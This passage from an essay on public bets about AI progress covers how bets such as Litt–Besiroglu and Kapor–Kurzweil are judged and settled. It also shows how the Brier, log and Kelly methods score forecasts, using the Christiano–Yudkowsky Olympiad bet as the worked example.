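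These shocks mostly hurt deBoer, since he needs all 17 conditions to hold. If there is a 20% chance that AI breaks at least one of them and, independently, a 5% chance that something else does, his chance of winning is 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%. In one-sixth of the cases where he loses, AI has broken none of the conditions.

Bettors sometimes count on causes other than AI progress to help them win. *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD* describes a bet on unemployment in which one participant explained his position partly by faster AI progress and partly by pessimism about American economic policy and the risk of a recession. He argued that the two were connected, because AI companies might displace workers if they kept doing well, and the stock market might crash if they did badly. Unemployment could rise in either case, so a win for him wouldn't show which of his reasons had been right.

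Bettors could add a clause that excludes disasters not mainly caused by AI, but they would then need a judge to decide what had caused a recession, and economists still argue about the causes of old ones. DeBoer chose statistics to avoid such arguments. He could have reduced the effect of these disasters on the bet by comparing, for example, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI with employment in the rest of the economy. A general recession would reduce both. Recessions hit some occupations harder than others, so the comparison wouldn't remove the problem, but it would need no judge and would come closer to what he and Alexander disagree about.

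## How bets are settled

After the deadline, the bettors gather the evidence, compare it with the bet's criteria, take any doubts to a judge, agree on who won and transfer the money. Even a carefully worded bet can fail at any of these steps.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Deadline | The bettors read the date differently, or one of them has died |
| Evidence | Nobody runs the test, or the only results come from a company with something to sell |
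| Criteria | The terms didn't foresee what happened |
| Judge | The judge has money on the result |
| Declaration | Nobody announces a winner, so outsiders think the bet is still open |
| Payment | The loser can't or won't pay |

Bettors can also skip most of these steps by agreeing on the result early. Daniel Litt, the mathematician who questioned the proof task in Marcus and Brundage's bet, settled his own bet this way in 2026, more than three and a half years before its deadline.

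### The Litt–Besiroglu bet

In March 2025 Litt, who teaches at the University of Toronto, mocked AI hype in a thread on X. In the discussion that followed, he said AI would probably do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades. Tamay Besiroglu expected it sooner and proposed a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750. At those odds, Besiroglu would expect to profit only if he thought his chance of winning was above 25%. He had taken the other side in the milestone bet, which he had conceded fifteen months earlier.

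Besiroglu and Litt worked out the terms on X, and Besiroglu also opened a market on Manifold where other people could trade on the question. Besiroglu (2025) explains in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* that he wins if the best AI models of March 2030 can write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal. The AI has to do original research without detailed guidance, and it can use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt roughly estimated that it costs this much to have a top mathematician produce such a paper. Litt himself would decide whether the papers were good enough.

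In January 2026 Litt still sounded doubtful in an interview with Epoch AI. He said the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as an easy or middling Olympiad problem. He thought the models were "just not that good" in number theory and algebraic geometry, his own fields. He saw the biggest obstacle as their inability to do any task that takes a person six months.

A month later, Litt wrote that he expected to lose the bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes him as saying that he had misjudged what existing models could do, let alone the next ones. In the same passage, he describes the standard as "the best few papers published in 2025", which is stricter than the wording on Manifold. One Manifold trader estimated that the *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year. A judge might have had to choose between the two standards, but Litt expected to lose even by the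 stricter one.

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had solved ten problems whose main results mathematicians had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 for each. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said there were some, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

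The failures matter because the bet limits the cost of a paper to $100,000. If Litt counted them, the cost of a paper would be the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. At $2,000 an attempt, an AI that succeeded once in fifty tries would still stay within the limit. The subject was a bigger problem, because the bet was about number theory and several of the ten results were in combinatorics.

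Litt conceded the following week. He told Be Giant that "it still has not happened", but he expected it to happen very soon. He had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models were producing excellent work in what he called a fairly small sliver of mathematics. He had also thought they lacked certain abilities that people need for research. Some proved easier to acquire than he expected, and the models could do without others because they were so much better than people in other ways.

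Litt had foreseen a situation much like this one. In a comment on the Manifold page, he said he wasn't sure what should happen if AI wrote great papers in some parts of number theory but not others. He promised to lean towards giving Besiroglu the win if the result was unclear.

### The price on Manifold

On October 28, 2025, traders in the market that Besiroglu had created gave AI a 63% chance of meeting the terms. Their estimate fell to 56% by December 17 and was back at 63% by April 19, 2026. At that probability, Besiroglu's side of the original bet had an expected value of about $380, based on a 63% chance of winning $750 and a 37% chance of losing $250.

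The price was no higher in April than in October, although the judge, Litt, had said in between that he expected to lose. He and the traders may have agreed, since a price of 63% implies that he has only a 37% chance of winning. Some traders were much more doubtful than Litt that he would lose. One put the chance in single digits because the models he had tried made serious mistakes on any question that wasn't fairly standard. The long wait for a payout probably held the price down too. Someone who bought at 63% in April and collected in March 2030 would earn about 12% a year in play money, and active traders may hope to do better elsewhere.

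Litt's concession ended his bet, but it doesn't by itself answer the market's question, which is about what AI can do in 2030. The Riemann proof comes closer, because Litt had told traders in May 2025 to expect a "yes" if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis on its own before 2030, even if it did nothing else of that quality. The proof arrived three and a half months after he conceded. A strict judge would still have to decide, as in Marcus and Brundage's bet, how much Levent Alpöge's part in the proof matters, and to see the computing bill. Still, the proof makes it much harder to argue that Litt conceded too soon.

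### Conceding early

A bettor who concedes early pays because of a forecast, before anyone has met the criteria. We can work out what this costs. Suppose Litt thought he still had a chance *q* of winning if he waited until 2030. He would then win $250 with probability *q* and lose $750 otherwise:

expected result of waiting = 250*q* − 750(1 − *q*) = 1,000*q* − 750

By conceding, he lost $750 for certain, which was on average 1,000*q* dollars worse than waiting. If *q* was 5%, conceding cost him $50, plus whatever he could have earned on the $750 in the meantime.

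In return, the winner gets the money years sooner, and both sides can stop keeping track of the bet. They may also avoid a tedious argument about the terms. After Barnett conceded the milestone bet, a reader predicted that OpenAI or Google would almost certainly meet the computing milestone by the end of 2023. Barnett answered that a $2 billion supercomputer wouldn't necessarily count if the company used it to train ten different models. He added that if he did win, it would probably be on a technicality, which he didn't find very interesting. Without the concession, the bettors might have had to settle whether such a computer counted.

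An early concession also shows the public that someone has changed their mind, and roughly when. If Litt had kept quiet until 2030, people would have learned less from his bet, and only after the answer was obvious.

Settling a bet early carries the risk that the forecast is wrong. One of the winners of the milestone bet accepted early payment but reserved the right to return the money "should the world turn out unexpectedly in our favor". This person was worried about fast AI progress and would have been glad to lose, and promised to spend the winnings on equipment for AI safety research. The condition made the payment closer to a deposit than a final settlement. Bettors who settle early should say whether the payment is final, or they could end up disputing whether the bet is over.

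Records of bets should also distinguish concessions from outcomes. Litt conceded his bet in August 2026, when AI had not yet met the terms. Recording that month as the date when AI reached the standard of the *Annals* would treat Litt's expectation as an observation.

Bettors also have no duty to concede before the deadline. In the exam bet, Caplan didn't concede when he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning, and a bettor who waits for the deadline is only asking for what both sides agreed to.

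### Judges who have money on the result

Litt judged his own bet, in which he stood to lose $750, much as Caplan judges his. Besiroglu had some reason to accept this, because few people can tell whether a number theory paper belongs in the *Annals*, and a mathematician who made an obviously unfair ruling in public would damage a reputation worth far more than $750. Litt's promise to favor Besiroglu in unclear cases also helped, because it settled in advance how Litt should handle his own doubts.

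Even an honest judge can change the standard for settling a bet without meaning to. In his interview with Epoch AI, Litt said that the best way to judge how hard a problem was may be to look at the proof afterwards. He also called this dangerous, because a mathematician who has just watched a model produce a proof can easily decide that the problem wasn't so hard after all.

Bettors could guard against this by mixing a few AI papers with recent papers by people, removing the names, and asking outside referees which ones they would accept. The referees might still recognise an AI's style, and they would know who produced a famous result, but they would have no stake in the bet and would apply the same standard to every paper.

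Litt also runs a market on Manifold, *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?* (2025), which resolves to "yes" if, in July 2028, he thinks that public AI tools do mathematical research better than most professionals. He has promised not to trade in it, which removes the conflict of interest, but traders still have to predict his opinion.

### The Kapor–Kurzweil wager

Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology, tried to keep a single person's opinion from deciding their bet. In 2002 Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kapor bet that none would. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges chat by text with people and a computer and try to tell which is which. The stakes are $20,000, according to *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002). The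 money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Turing didn't say how long the conversations should last or how expert the judges should be, so the bettors had to write their own rules. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets them out. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their representatives, sit on a committee and together choose a third member with a middle position. If they can't agree, the Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that administers the bet, chooses for them. The committee then appoints three judges and three people to compete against the computer. The judges must not know these three people, even by reputation.

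Each judge interviews all four candidates by text for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total. The candidates may invent their life stories. Afterwards each judge says whether each candidate is a human or a machine, and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer has to do two things:

- It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- Its median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the three people.

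The second condition rules out a computer that judges accept as human but find odder than the other candidates. It also means a perfect imitation could fail. If judges cannot tell the computer from the people, and each names exactly one candidate as the machine, each picks the computer a quarter of the time, so it fools at least two of them 84% of the time. It would meet the ranking condition at least half the time, because at least two of the four candidates meet it in any set of results and the computer is as likely as any other to be among them.

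A session consists of at least three such trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. If there are three independent trials and it has a 40% chance of passing each, it has a 78% chance of passing at least one but only a 6% chance of passing all three. The committee is supposed to settle details like this. Anyone who calls for a session before the final one in 2029 has to pay for it. Judges and competitors must be humans whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, for example by using an external computer. Read strictly, that could rule out anyone who regularly consults a chatbot.

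People began claiming victory for computers long before 2029. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old boy, had passed the Turing test in five-minute chats. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that Kurzweil published a conversation with the chatbot to show how poor it was, rather than try to claim the $20,000 for his foundation, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

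Modern language models are far better than Goostman, and researchers have reported that some pass short tests too. These reports don't settle the bet, because neither the committee nor its judges took part, and because a short test is much easier. Suppose a judge has a 10% chance of noticing something suspicious in any five minutes. The computer would go undetected in 90% of five-minute chats but only 0.9²⁴, or 8%, of two-hour ones. Its chance of fooling two of three judges for two hours would be about 2%. The drop would be less steep with real judges, who probably notice most problems early on, but even a high score over five minutes is weak evidence of how a computer would do over two hours.

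Forecasters expect Kurzweil to win his bet. In September 2025, the 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave him an 85% chance. On a separate Metaculus question about a long and demanding Turing test, the median date was April 2029, which means forecasters saw a 50% chance of a later date. Either forecasters think the wager's rules are easier, or the smaller group that answered the second question was more cautious.

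Kapor's prediction is worded "by 2029", which could mean before the year begins, but the rules give Kurzweil until the end of 2029. The rules also allow the two men to change any rule that proves unfair, impractical or contrary to what Turing intended, so they can fill the other gaps if they agree on how.

### When a market needs an answer

Two people who discover a problem with their bet can compromise or call it off. This is harder in a market, where every clarification makes some traders richer and others poorer. Besiroglu's market had 293 traders by April 2026. On Manifold, the person who creates a question normally decides the answer, while on Metaculus the platform's staff do.

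In a dispute over Besiroglu's question, for example, a trader asked whether a single published paper would be enough or whether AI had to be able to write such papers repeatedly. Besiroglu replied by posting ChatGPT's interpretation of the terms. When the trader asked why the creator of a market was using a chatbot to explain it, Besiroglu answered that ChatGPT was good at reading comprehension.

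Litt then wrote that the bet was about a capability, so the AI had to be able to repeat its success, though a single result like an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be enough. The first trader called this reasonable. Another told Litt that he was wrong about what the market meant, but stopped after someone pointed out that Litt was the judge. Litt agreed that the point was subtle. Manifold added an AI-written summary of the ruling to the question, so later traders could see it.

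The dispute was easy to settle because it arose almost five years before the deadline and the judge was available to answer questions. The same dispute would have been much more bitter in 2030 if one *Annals*-quality paper existed and half the traders were about to lose.

Traders also worried about the evidence. One trader could easily imagine a company claiming that its AI had worked alone when people had guided it, because hundreds of billions of dollars are available to companies that seem to be making progress. In another comment, a trader complained that more than six months after AI won gold at the 2025 Olympiad, nobody outside the companies knew exactly how. A market creator can do little about this except require that outsiders be able to run the model themselves.

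But such a requirement can make a correct prediction lose the bet. The official challenge behind Yudkowsky and Christiano's question about the Olympiad had a similar clause, which required developers to release their AI publicly before the first day of the contest. On Manifold, Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said that his forecast was only about technical ability. The market avoids the problem by resolving to "yes" if either man acknowledges that an AI has succeeded. This works only because both men care about their reputations for honesty, since either could stay silent.

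### Deaths, lost data and unpaid stakes

Bettors have made different arrangements in case one of them dies. If Kapor or Kurzweil can't take part, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone to represent his views, based on the essay he wrote explaining why he would win. Caplan's heirs keep Barnett's stake in the exam bet, while a death cancels payment in Caplan's bet with Karnofsky. Only appointing a representative lets the argument continue and keeps the money at stake, but it needs an institution that will still exist decades later.

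The data needed to settle a bet can also stop being published before the bet ends. When OpenAI stopped rating its models for persuasion, AI Digest had to drop its question about that rating. Bettors can prepare for this by naming a second source in the terms and agreeing to return the stakes if both sources disappear.

Courts are unlikely to help a winner collect a few hundred dollars from a bet made on social media. Bettors who do not trust each other can pay in advance, as Barnett did for the exam bet, or leave the money with a third party. Most rely on reputation. This failed in 1978, when Kozdrowicki did not pay Levy, but it worked in the milestone bet. One of the winners of that bet edited a public comment twice, first to confirm Barnett's payment and then Besiroglu's.

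## How forecasts and bets are scored

To measure how much better the winner's forecast was in a bet, we need the probabilities both sides stated beforehand, because the result only shows who won. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote down their probabilities when they disagreed about whether AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. They staked what Christiano called "epistemic credit" rather than money.

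### The Olympiad bet

During the argument in November 2021, Christiano first gave AI a 4% chance of gold, then raised it to 8% the same week after looking up past problems and medal cutoffs. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In February 2022, Christiano published his 8% and Yudkowsky's 16% in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), along with his own 4% forecast that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests. After emailing Yudkowsky, he decided to treat "at least 16%" as exactly 16%.

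Christiano later spelled out his conditions in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The developers had to finish the AI before July 15, 2025, and could not adjust it after seeing the problems. The AI had 4.5 hours on each of the contest's two days, and a partly correct solution earned no credit. The developers couldn't run it a hundred times and report the best attempt. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

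Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced results that July. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's model had solved five of the six problems within the time limit, scoring 35 points out of 42. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the model's answers but did not check the system that produced them. OpenAI's model solved the same five problems, and three former medalists graded its proofs for the company. Mowshowitz (2025) points out in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that 35 was exactly the cutoff for gold and that neither model solved problem six, the hardest. Christiano acknowledged that AI had won gold, and Manifold's market resolved to "yes" that December. Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem turned out well, since neither model solved it, but Yudkowsky had given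 no number to compare it with.

The result depended partly on chance in which problems were chosen. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If another problem had been as hard as the sixth, both models might have missed the medal.

### The Brier score

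The most widely used score for probabilities comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing for meteorologists who had argued for half a century about how to grade a forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the score is:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. Christiano gave the gold medal a probability of 8%, so his score is (0.08 − 1)², or 0.85. Yudkowsky gave it 16%, so his is (0.16 − 1)², or 0.71. Yudkowsky did better, but a forecast of 50% would have beaten both with a score of 0.25.

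Brier wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but states *x*. By her own estimate, her average score will be:

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

She can't change *p*(1 − *p*), which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The other term, (*x* − *p*)², is zero when she states her true probability and positive otherwise, so reporting any other probability makes her expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the first clear statement of the idea to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who later lost the chess bet to Levy.

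### The logarithmic score

The other common proper scoring rule uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log score = −log₂(probability stated for the actual outcome)

Scores computed with base-2 logarithms are in bits, and lower is again better. Yudkowsky's score is 2.64 bits and Christiano's is 3.64. The gap is exactly one bit because Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability Christiano did. If AI had failed, Christiano would have scored 0.12 bits and Yudkowsky 0.25, putting Christiano ahead by only 0.13 bits.

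Christiano announced these rewards in advance: one bit for Yudkowsky if he won, or an eighth of a bit for himself. The rewards were unequal because both men thought a gold medal was unlikely. If its true chance was 8%, Christiano would come out ahead by an average of 0.04 bits, and if it was 16%, Yudkowsky would come out ahead by an average of 0.05. Christiano also pointed out that Yudkowsky could earn more credit by committing to a higher probability. At 30%, Yudkowsky would have won by 1.9 bits.

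The log score also rewards honesty. Suppose again that a forecaster believes *p* and states *x*. Raising *x* slightly improves her score if the event happens and worsens it if it doesn't. On average, the gain is proportional to *p*/*x* and the loss to (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*). These are equal only when *x* is *p*, so her average score is highest when she states what she believes.

Some reasonable-looking scores don't have this property. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists the Brier and log scores alongside the absolute error, which is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. The table shows the average scores that someone who believes the probability is 16% should expect from stating various probabilities.

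| Stated probability | Brier score | Log score (bits) | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.160 | Infinite | 0.16 |
| 8% | 0.141 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| 16% | 0.134 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.154 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

Under absolute error, a forecaster who thinks an event is less than 50% likely gets the best expected score by claiming it is impossible. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is no better. By that measure, Christiano and Yudkowsky were both wrong, and neither had any reason to consider whether the chance was 8% or 16%.

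### When the two scores disagree

A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will do best in the long run under either score. But Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose events of some kind happen 10% of the time, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 30%. The forecaster who says 1% has the better average Brier score, 0.10 against 0.13, but the worse average log score, 0.68 bits against 0.64.

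The rankings differ because the log score has no upper limit. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by July 2025. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.95, not much worse than Christiano's 0.85, but a log score of 5.4 bits against his 3.6. The choice of score therefore matters a lot for people who gave very low odds to AI results that later happened. Two of the largest forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, use the Brier score and the log score respectively.

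Calibration can't settle such comparisons. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecast is more useful, and both proper scores rank her ahead.

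### Money won

A bettor's winnings give a score in dollars, but that score depends on who took the other side. Yudkowsky and Christiano could have bet at odds that implied a 12% chance of gold, halfway between their forecasts. If Yudkowsky had staked $100 at those odds, he would have won $733.

Yudkowsky would have done much worse on Manifold. In early 2022, a commenter on Christiano's post reported betting the price down from 58% to 40%. At either price, someone who put the probability of a gold medal at 16% would naturally have bet against it and lost. Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's but worse than the market's, so whether it would have made money depended on which of them he bet against.

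The profit also depends on when the bet is placed. A $100 bet on gold earned $150 when the price was 40%. At another point before the contest, the price was 82%, and the same bet earned only $22.

Winnings also don't reflect how confident each bettor was. At odds of 12%, someone who gave gold a 13% chance would have won as much as someone who staked the same amount and gave it 90%, though their Brier scores would be 0.76 and 0.01. A large bet can also outweigh several small ones. Someone who wins nine $10 bets at even odds and loses one $100 bet is $10 down.

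### The Kelly rule

For one kind of bettor, though, money and accuracy do match. The Kelly rule tells a bettor what share of her wealth to stake if she wants it to grow as fast as possible over many bets. If she thinks an event has probability *p* and a contract that pays $1 costs *q*, with *p* above *q*, she should stake:

share of wealth = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

Each dollar staked becomes 1/*q* dollars if the event happens. Adding that payout to the money she kept back, her wealth is multiplied by:

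- *p*/*q* if the event happens
- (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) if it doesn't

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) show in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that the same two results hold for a bettor who thinks the price is too high and bets against the event. The logarithm of *p*/*q* is the difference between the market's log score and hers. These logarithms add up over a series of bets, so her total growth measures how far she has beaten the market's log score.

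Suppose Christiano and Yudkowsky had each brought $1,000 to a market with no other traders. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that when all traders follow the Kelly rule, the market price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Here the price would be 12%, and Christiano would stake about $333 against gold while Yudkowsky would stake about $45 on it.

| | Christiano (8%) | Yudkowsky (16%) | Ratio of the larger sum to the smaller |
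|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contest | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1 |
| AI wins gold | $667 | $1,333 | 2 |
| AI doesn't | $1,045 | $955 | 1.095 |

A ratio of 2 is one bit and a ratio of 1.095 is 0.13 bits, the same as the differences in log score. These ratios are also the likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule, so a market of Kelly bettors shifts money towards accurate traders just as a Bayesian would shift belief towards their forecasts. Christiano had this analogy in mind when he offered one bit of credit. At first he also suggested that readers double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own if AI won gold. He stopped recommending this after a commenter objected that neither man had put much work into the question.

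If a bettor follows the Kelly rule, her stake also reveals the exact probability she assigns, while an ordinary bet gives only a bound on it. In Moll's growth bet, the break-even probability was 20%. Someone with $100,000 who followed the Kelly rule and staked $10,000 on fast growth would therefore have put its chance at 28%.

Few public bettors choose a stake this way, and outsiders seldom know how much money a bettor has. Even professional gamblers often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, because the full amount produces alarming swings in their wealth. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fraction is equivalent to betting the full Kelly amount on a forecast between one's own and the market's. If Yudkowsky had staked half the Kelly amount at a price of 12%, he would have bet exactly like a full Kelly bettor who believed 14%, and his profit would have measured that 14%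 forecast rather than his own.

### Which questions count

Yudkowsky gained one bit over Christiano when AI won the gold medal. If Christiano had given 8% and Yudkowsky 16% on a series of similar questions, Christiano would have needed eight failures by AI to make up for that one success. Their relative scores would therefore depend mostly on how many questions where AI succeeded, and how many where it failed, somebody had put on the list.

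Small differences in wording can change the result. Another market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold* (2025), asked about the same contest but required that people outside the lab be able to use the AI. It resolved to "no". Christiano has said he would have given about 10% instead of 8% if developers had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Against a 10% forecast, Yudkowsky's advantage would shrink from 1 bit to 0.68 bits.

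The bettors' choices also affect the list of questions. Christiano thought the Olympiad question suffered from adverse selection, since Yudkowsky had picked the prediction he most disagreed with. Yudkowsky had also named events that he considered less likely than Christiano did, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends. Such questions would have let Yudkowsky make some very surprising predictions of his own, but the two couldn't find a clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

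An average Brier score also depends on how predictable the questions are. A forecaster who always says 5% for events that happen 5% of the time will average 0.0475, while one who always says 50% for events that happen half the time will average 0.25, though neither has shown more skill. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions of each type. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% on the rest averages 0.125. Another, who knows only how often the rare events happen but scores 0.15 on the rest, averages about 0.10 overall and appears to be better.

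Evaluators usually adjust for difficulty by subtracting the score that a crowd of forecasters earned on the same question. Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring AI forecasters this way because otherwise an AI could match human performance just by finding the crowd's forecast online and copying it. But the adjustment doesn't correct for which questions were chosen. About half of the 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues counted in ForecastBench, a test for AI forecasters, came from one database of armed conflicts, so a good score there may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

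A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts from someone who wants the best average score, but a contestant who only wants the prize for first place may do better by gambling. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who said he structured his answers to maximize his chance of winning. In a contest about AI, most answers depend on the overall pace of progress. A contestant could assume very fast progress throughout and finish near the top if it came, while an honest forecaster who allowed for slower progress too would finish in the middle.

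### Forecasts that change

Christiano and Yudkowsky's numbers stayed the same for more than three years, while other forecasters kept revising theirs. In a series of crowd forecasts that Mowshowitz reproduces, the median date for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later and 2026 in July 2024. The crowd's score depends on which forecast we grade, since the first was off by 18 years and the last by one.

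Scoring sites need a rule for scoring revised forecasts. Suppose someone had held Christiano's 8% for three years and then moved to 82% for the last six months. Her final forecast earns an excellent Brier score of 0.03, but if the site averages her score over the whole period, she gets 0.73. The average is fairer to people who predicted the result early, while the final score better measures how well she understood AI just before the contest. Neither should be compared with the score of someone who forecast only once.

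Early revisions can greatly affect a forecaster's score. If Christiano had kept his original 4% forecast, Yudkowsky would have beaten him by two bits instead of one. Christiano raised his forecast during a week in which AI made no progress, simply because he had looked at the problems, which Barnett failed to do before offering his milestone bet.

### Bets that resolve early

Many AI bets are on whether something will happen before a deadline. As in Moll's growth bet, the person who expects it can win as soon as it happens, but the person who doubts it can't win until the deadline. A count of the bets settled so far will therefore favor people who expect fast progress.

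Suppose people make 100 ten-year bets on AI milestones. Each milestone has a 30% chance of happening, spread evenly over the ten years. After five years, 15 milestones have happened and the other 85 bets are still open. The table compares a forecaster who correctly said 30% for every milestone with an enthusiast who said 90%.

| Bets included | Average Brier score at 30% | Average Brier score at 90% |
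|---|---|---|
| The 15 settled after five years | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| All 100 after ten years | 0.21 | 0.57 |

Halfway through, the enthusiast's record looks almost perfect, although most of his predictions will fail. Early concessions can add to the bias. Barnett conceded his 2030 bet in 2023 and Litt conceded his in 2026, so both already count as wins for fast progress, while a doubter with an equally strong position in another bet may have to wait until the deadline to win.

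Bets on the end of the world have the opposite bias. If Yudkowsky or Colbourn wins, nobody will be left to record it, so the record can only show wins for Caplan.

The same problem affects tests of AI forecasters, which often use old questions with known answers. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because the traveler couldn't know it was no until 2040. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had resolved early in this way, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another dataset, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. An AI that knew the date of the test could answer these questions without forecasting.

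Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of scoring. For public bets, that means leaving early wins out of the score until the deadline passes, which could take decades. Forecasters can shorten the wait by giving probabilities for several dates, as LEAP's panelists do. In the example above, a forecaster who said 15% within five years and 30% within ten could be scored on all 100 milestones after five years, with the 85 that hadn't happened counting as "no".

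## What one result or a winning streak can show

When a public bet ends, the winner's supporters usually say that the winner understood the world better than the loser, and that people should now take the winner's other opinions more seriously. The likelihood ratio, used earlier for Caplan's update after GPT-4's first A, also measures how strongly a result supports such claims.

### Winning because nothing happened

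In Moll's growth bet, the sceptics win if American output per person hasn't risen by 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Suppose one view of AI gives such growth a 40% chance and a rival view gives it 5%. The result would change the odds between the two views by a factor of:

- 40% / 5% = 8 towards the fast-growth view, if the growth arrives
- 95% / 60% = 1.6 towards the sceptical view, if it doesn't

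A reader who began undecided would be 89% confident in the fast-growth view after a boom, but only 61% confident in the sceptical view after a quiet 2033. The sceptics would still collect their full $60,000, but the quiet result would be weak evidence for their view because it had a 60% chance even under the fast-growth view. It would take almost five independent quiet results to balance one boom.

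Sceptics can't fix this by being more confident, as the table shows.

| Sceptic's probability of fast growth | Factor against the sceptic if it arrives | Factor for the sceptic if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 1.50 |
| 5% | 8 | 1.58 |
| 1% | 40 | 1.65 |
| 0.1% | 400 | 1.67 |

A sceptic who lowers their forecast from 5% to 0.1% gains almost no extra credit from a quiet result, but a boom would count against them by a factor fifty times as large. The last column depends mostly on the other side's forecast. If the enthusiasts had said 90% instead of 40%, a quiet 2033 would count against them by a factor of 9.5. Sceptics who want a win to be strong evidence therefore do better against opponents who are nearly certain of a boom.

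Even a large factor may not produce agreement. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may keep disagreeing because of their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. Suppose a technologist starts with 50% confidence in the fast-growth view and an economist with 2%. After a boom, the same factor of 8 would take them to 89% and 14%. They would still disagree about what had caused the growth, even if they accepted the same figures.

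### Bryan Caplan's twenty wins

We can learn little from one win by default, but Caplan has won many bets. In 2008 he bet the columnist Mark Steyn $100 that no large country would officially leave the European Union before January 1, 2020. Britain was still a member on that day. Caplan announced on Econlib that the win brought his public record to 20 wins and no losses. How surprising that record is depends on his chance of winning each bet.

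| Chance of winning each bet | Chance of winning all twenty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 80% | 1 in 87 |
| 95% | 1 in 3 |

Sumner, writing on Econlib the same day, started from the first row. He thought the bets were close enough to even odds on average to make the record extraordinary. But he also estimated that he would have won about 16 of the 20 himself, because Caplan had usually taken the more sensible side, and the second row uses that estimate.

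The odds varied widely. In the first bet on his published list, Caplan (2016) risked $200 to win $1 if Ron Paul, a long-shot candidate, did not become the next president. The break-even probability was 99.5%, so the win is almost no evidence of skill. Leaving it out cuts the million-to-one figure in half. Caplan also bet Cowen, at odds of 10 to 1 in Caplan's favor, that American unemployment would fall below 5% within twenty years. He needed only a 9% chance of winning to break even, and he won.

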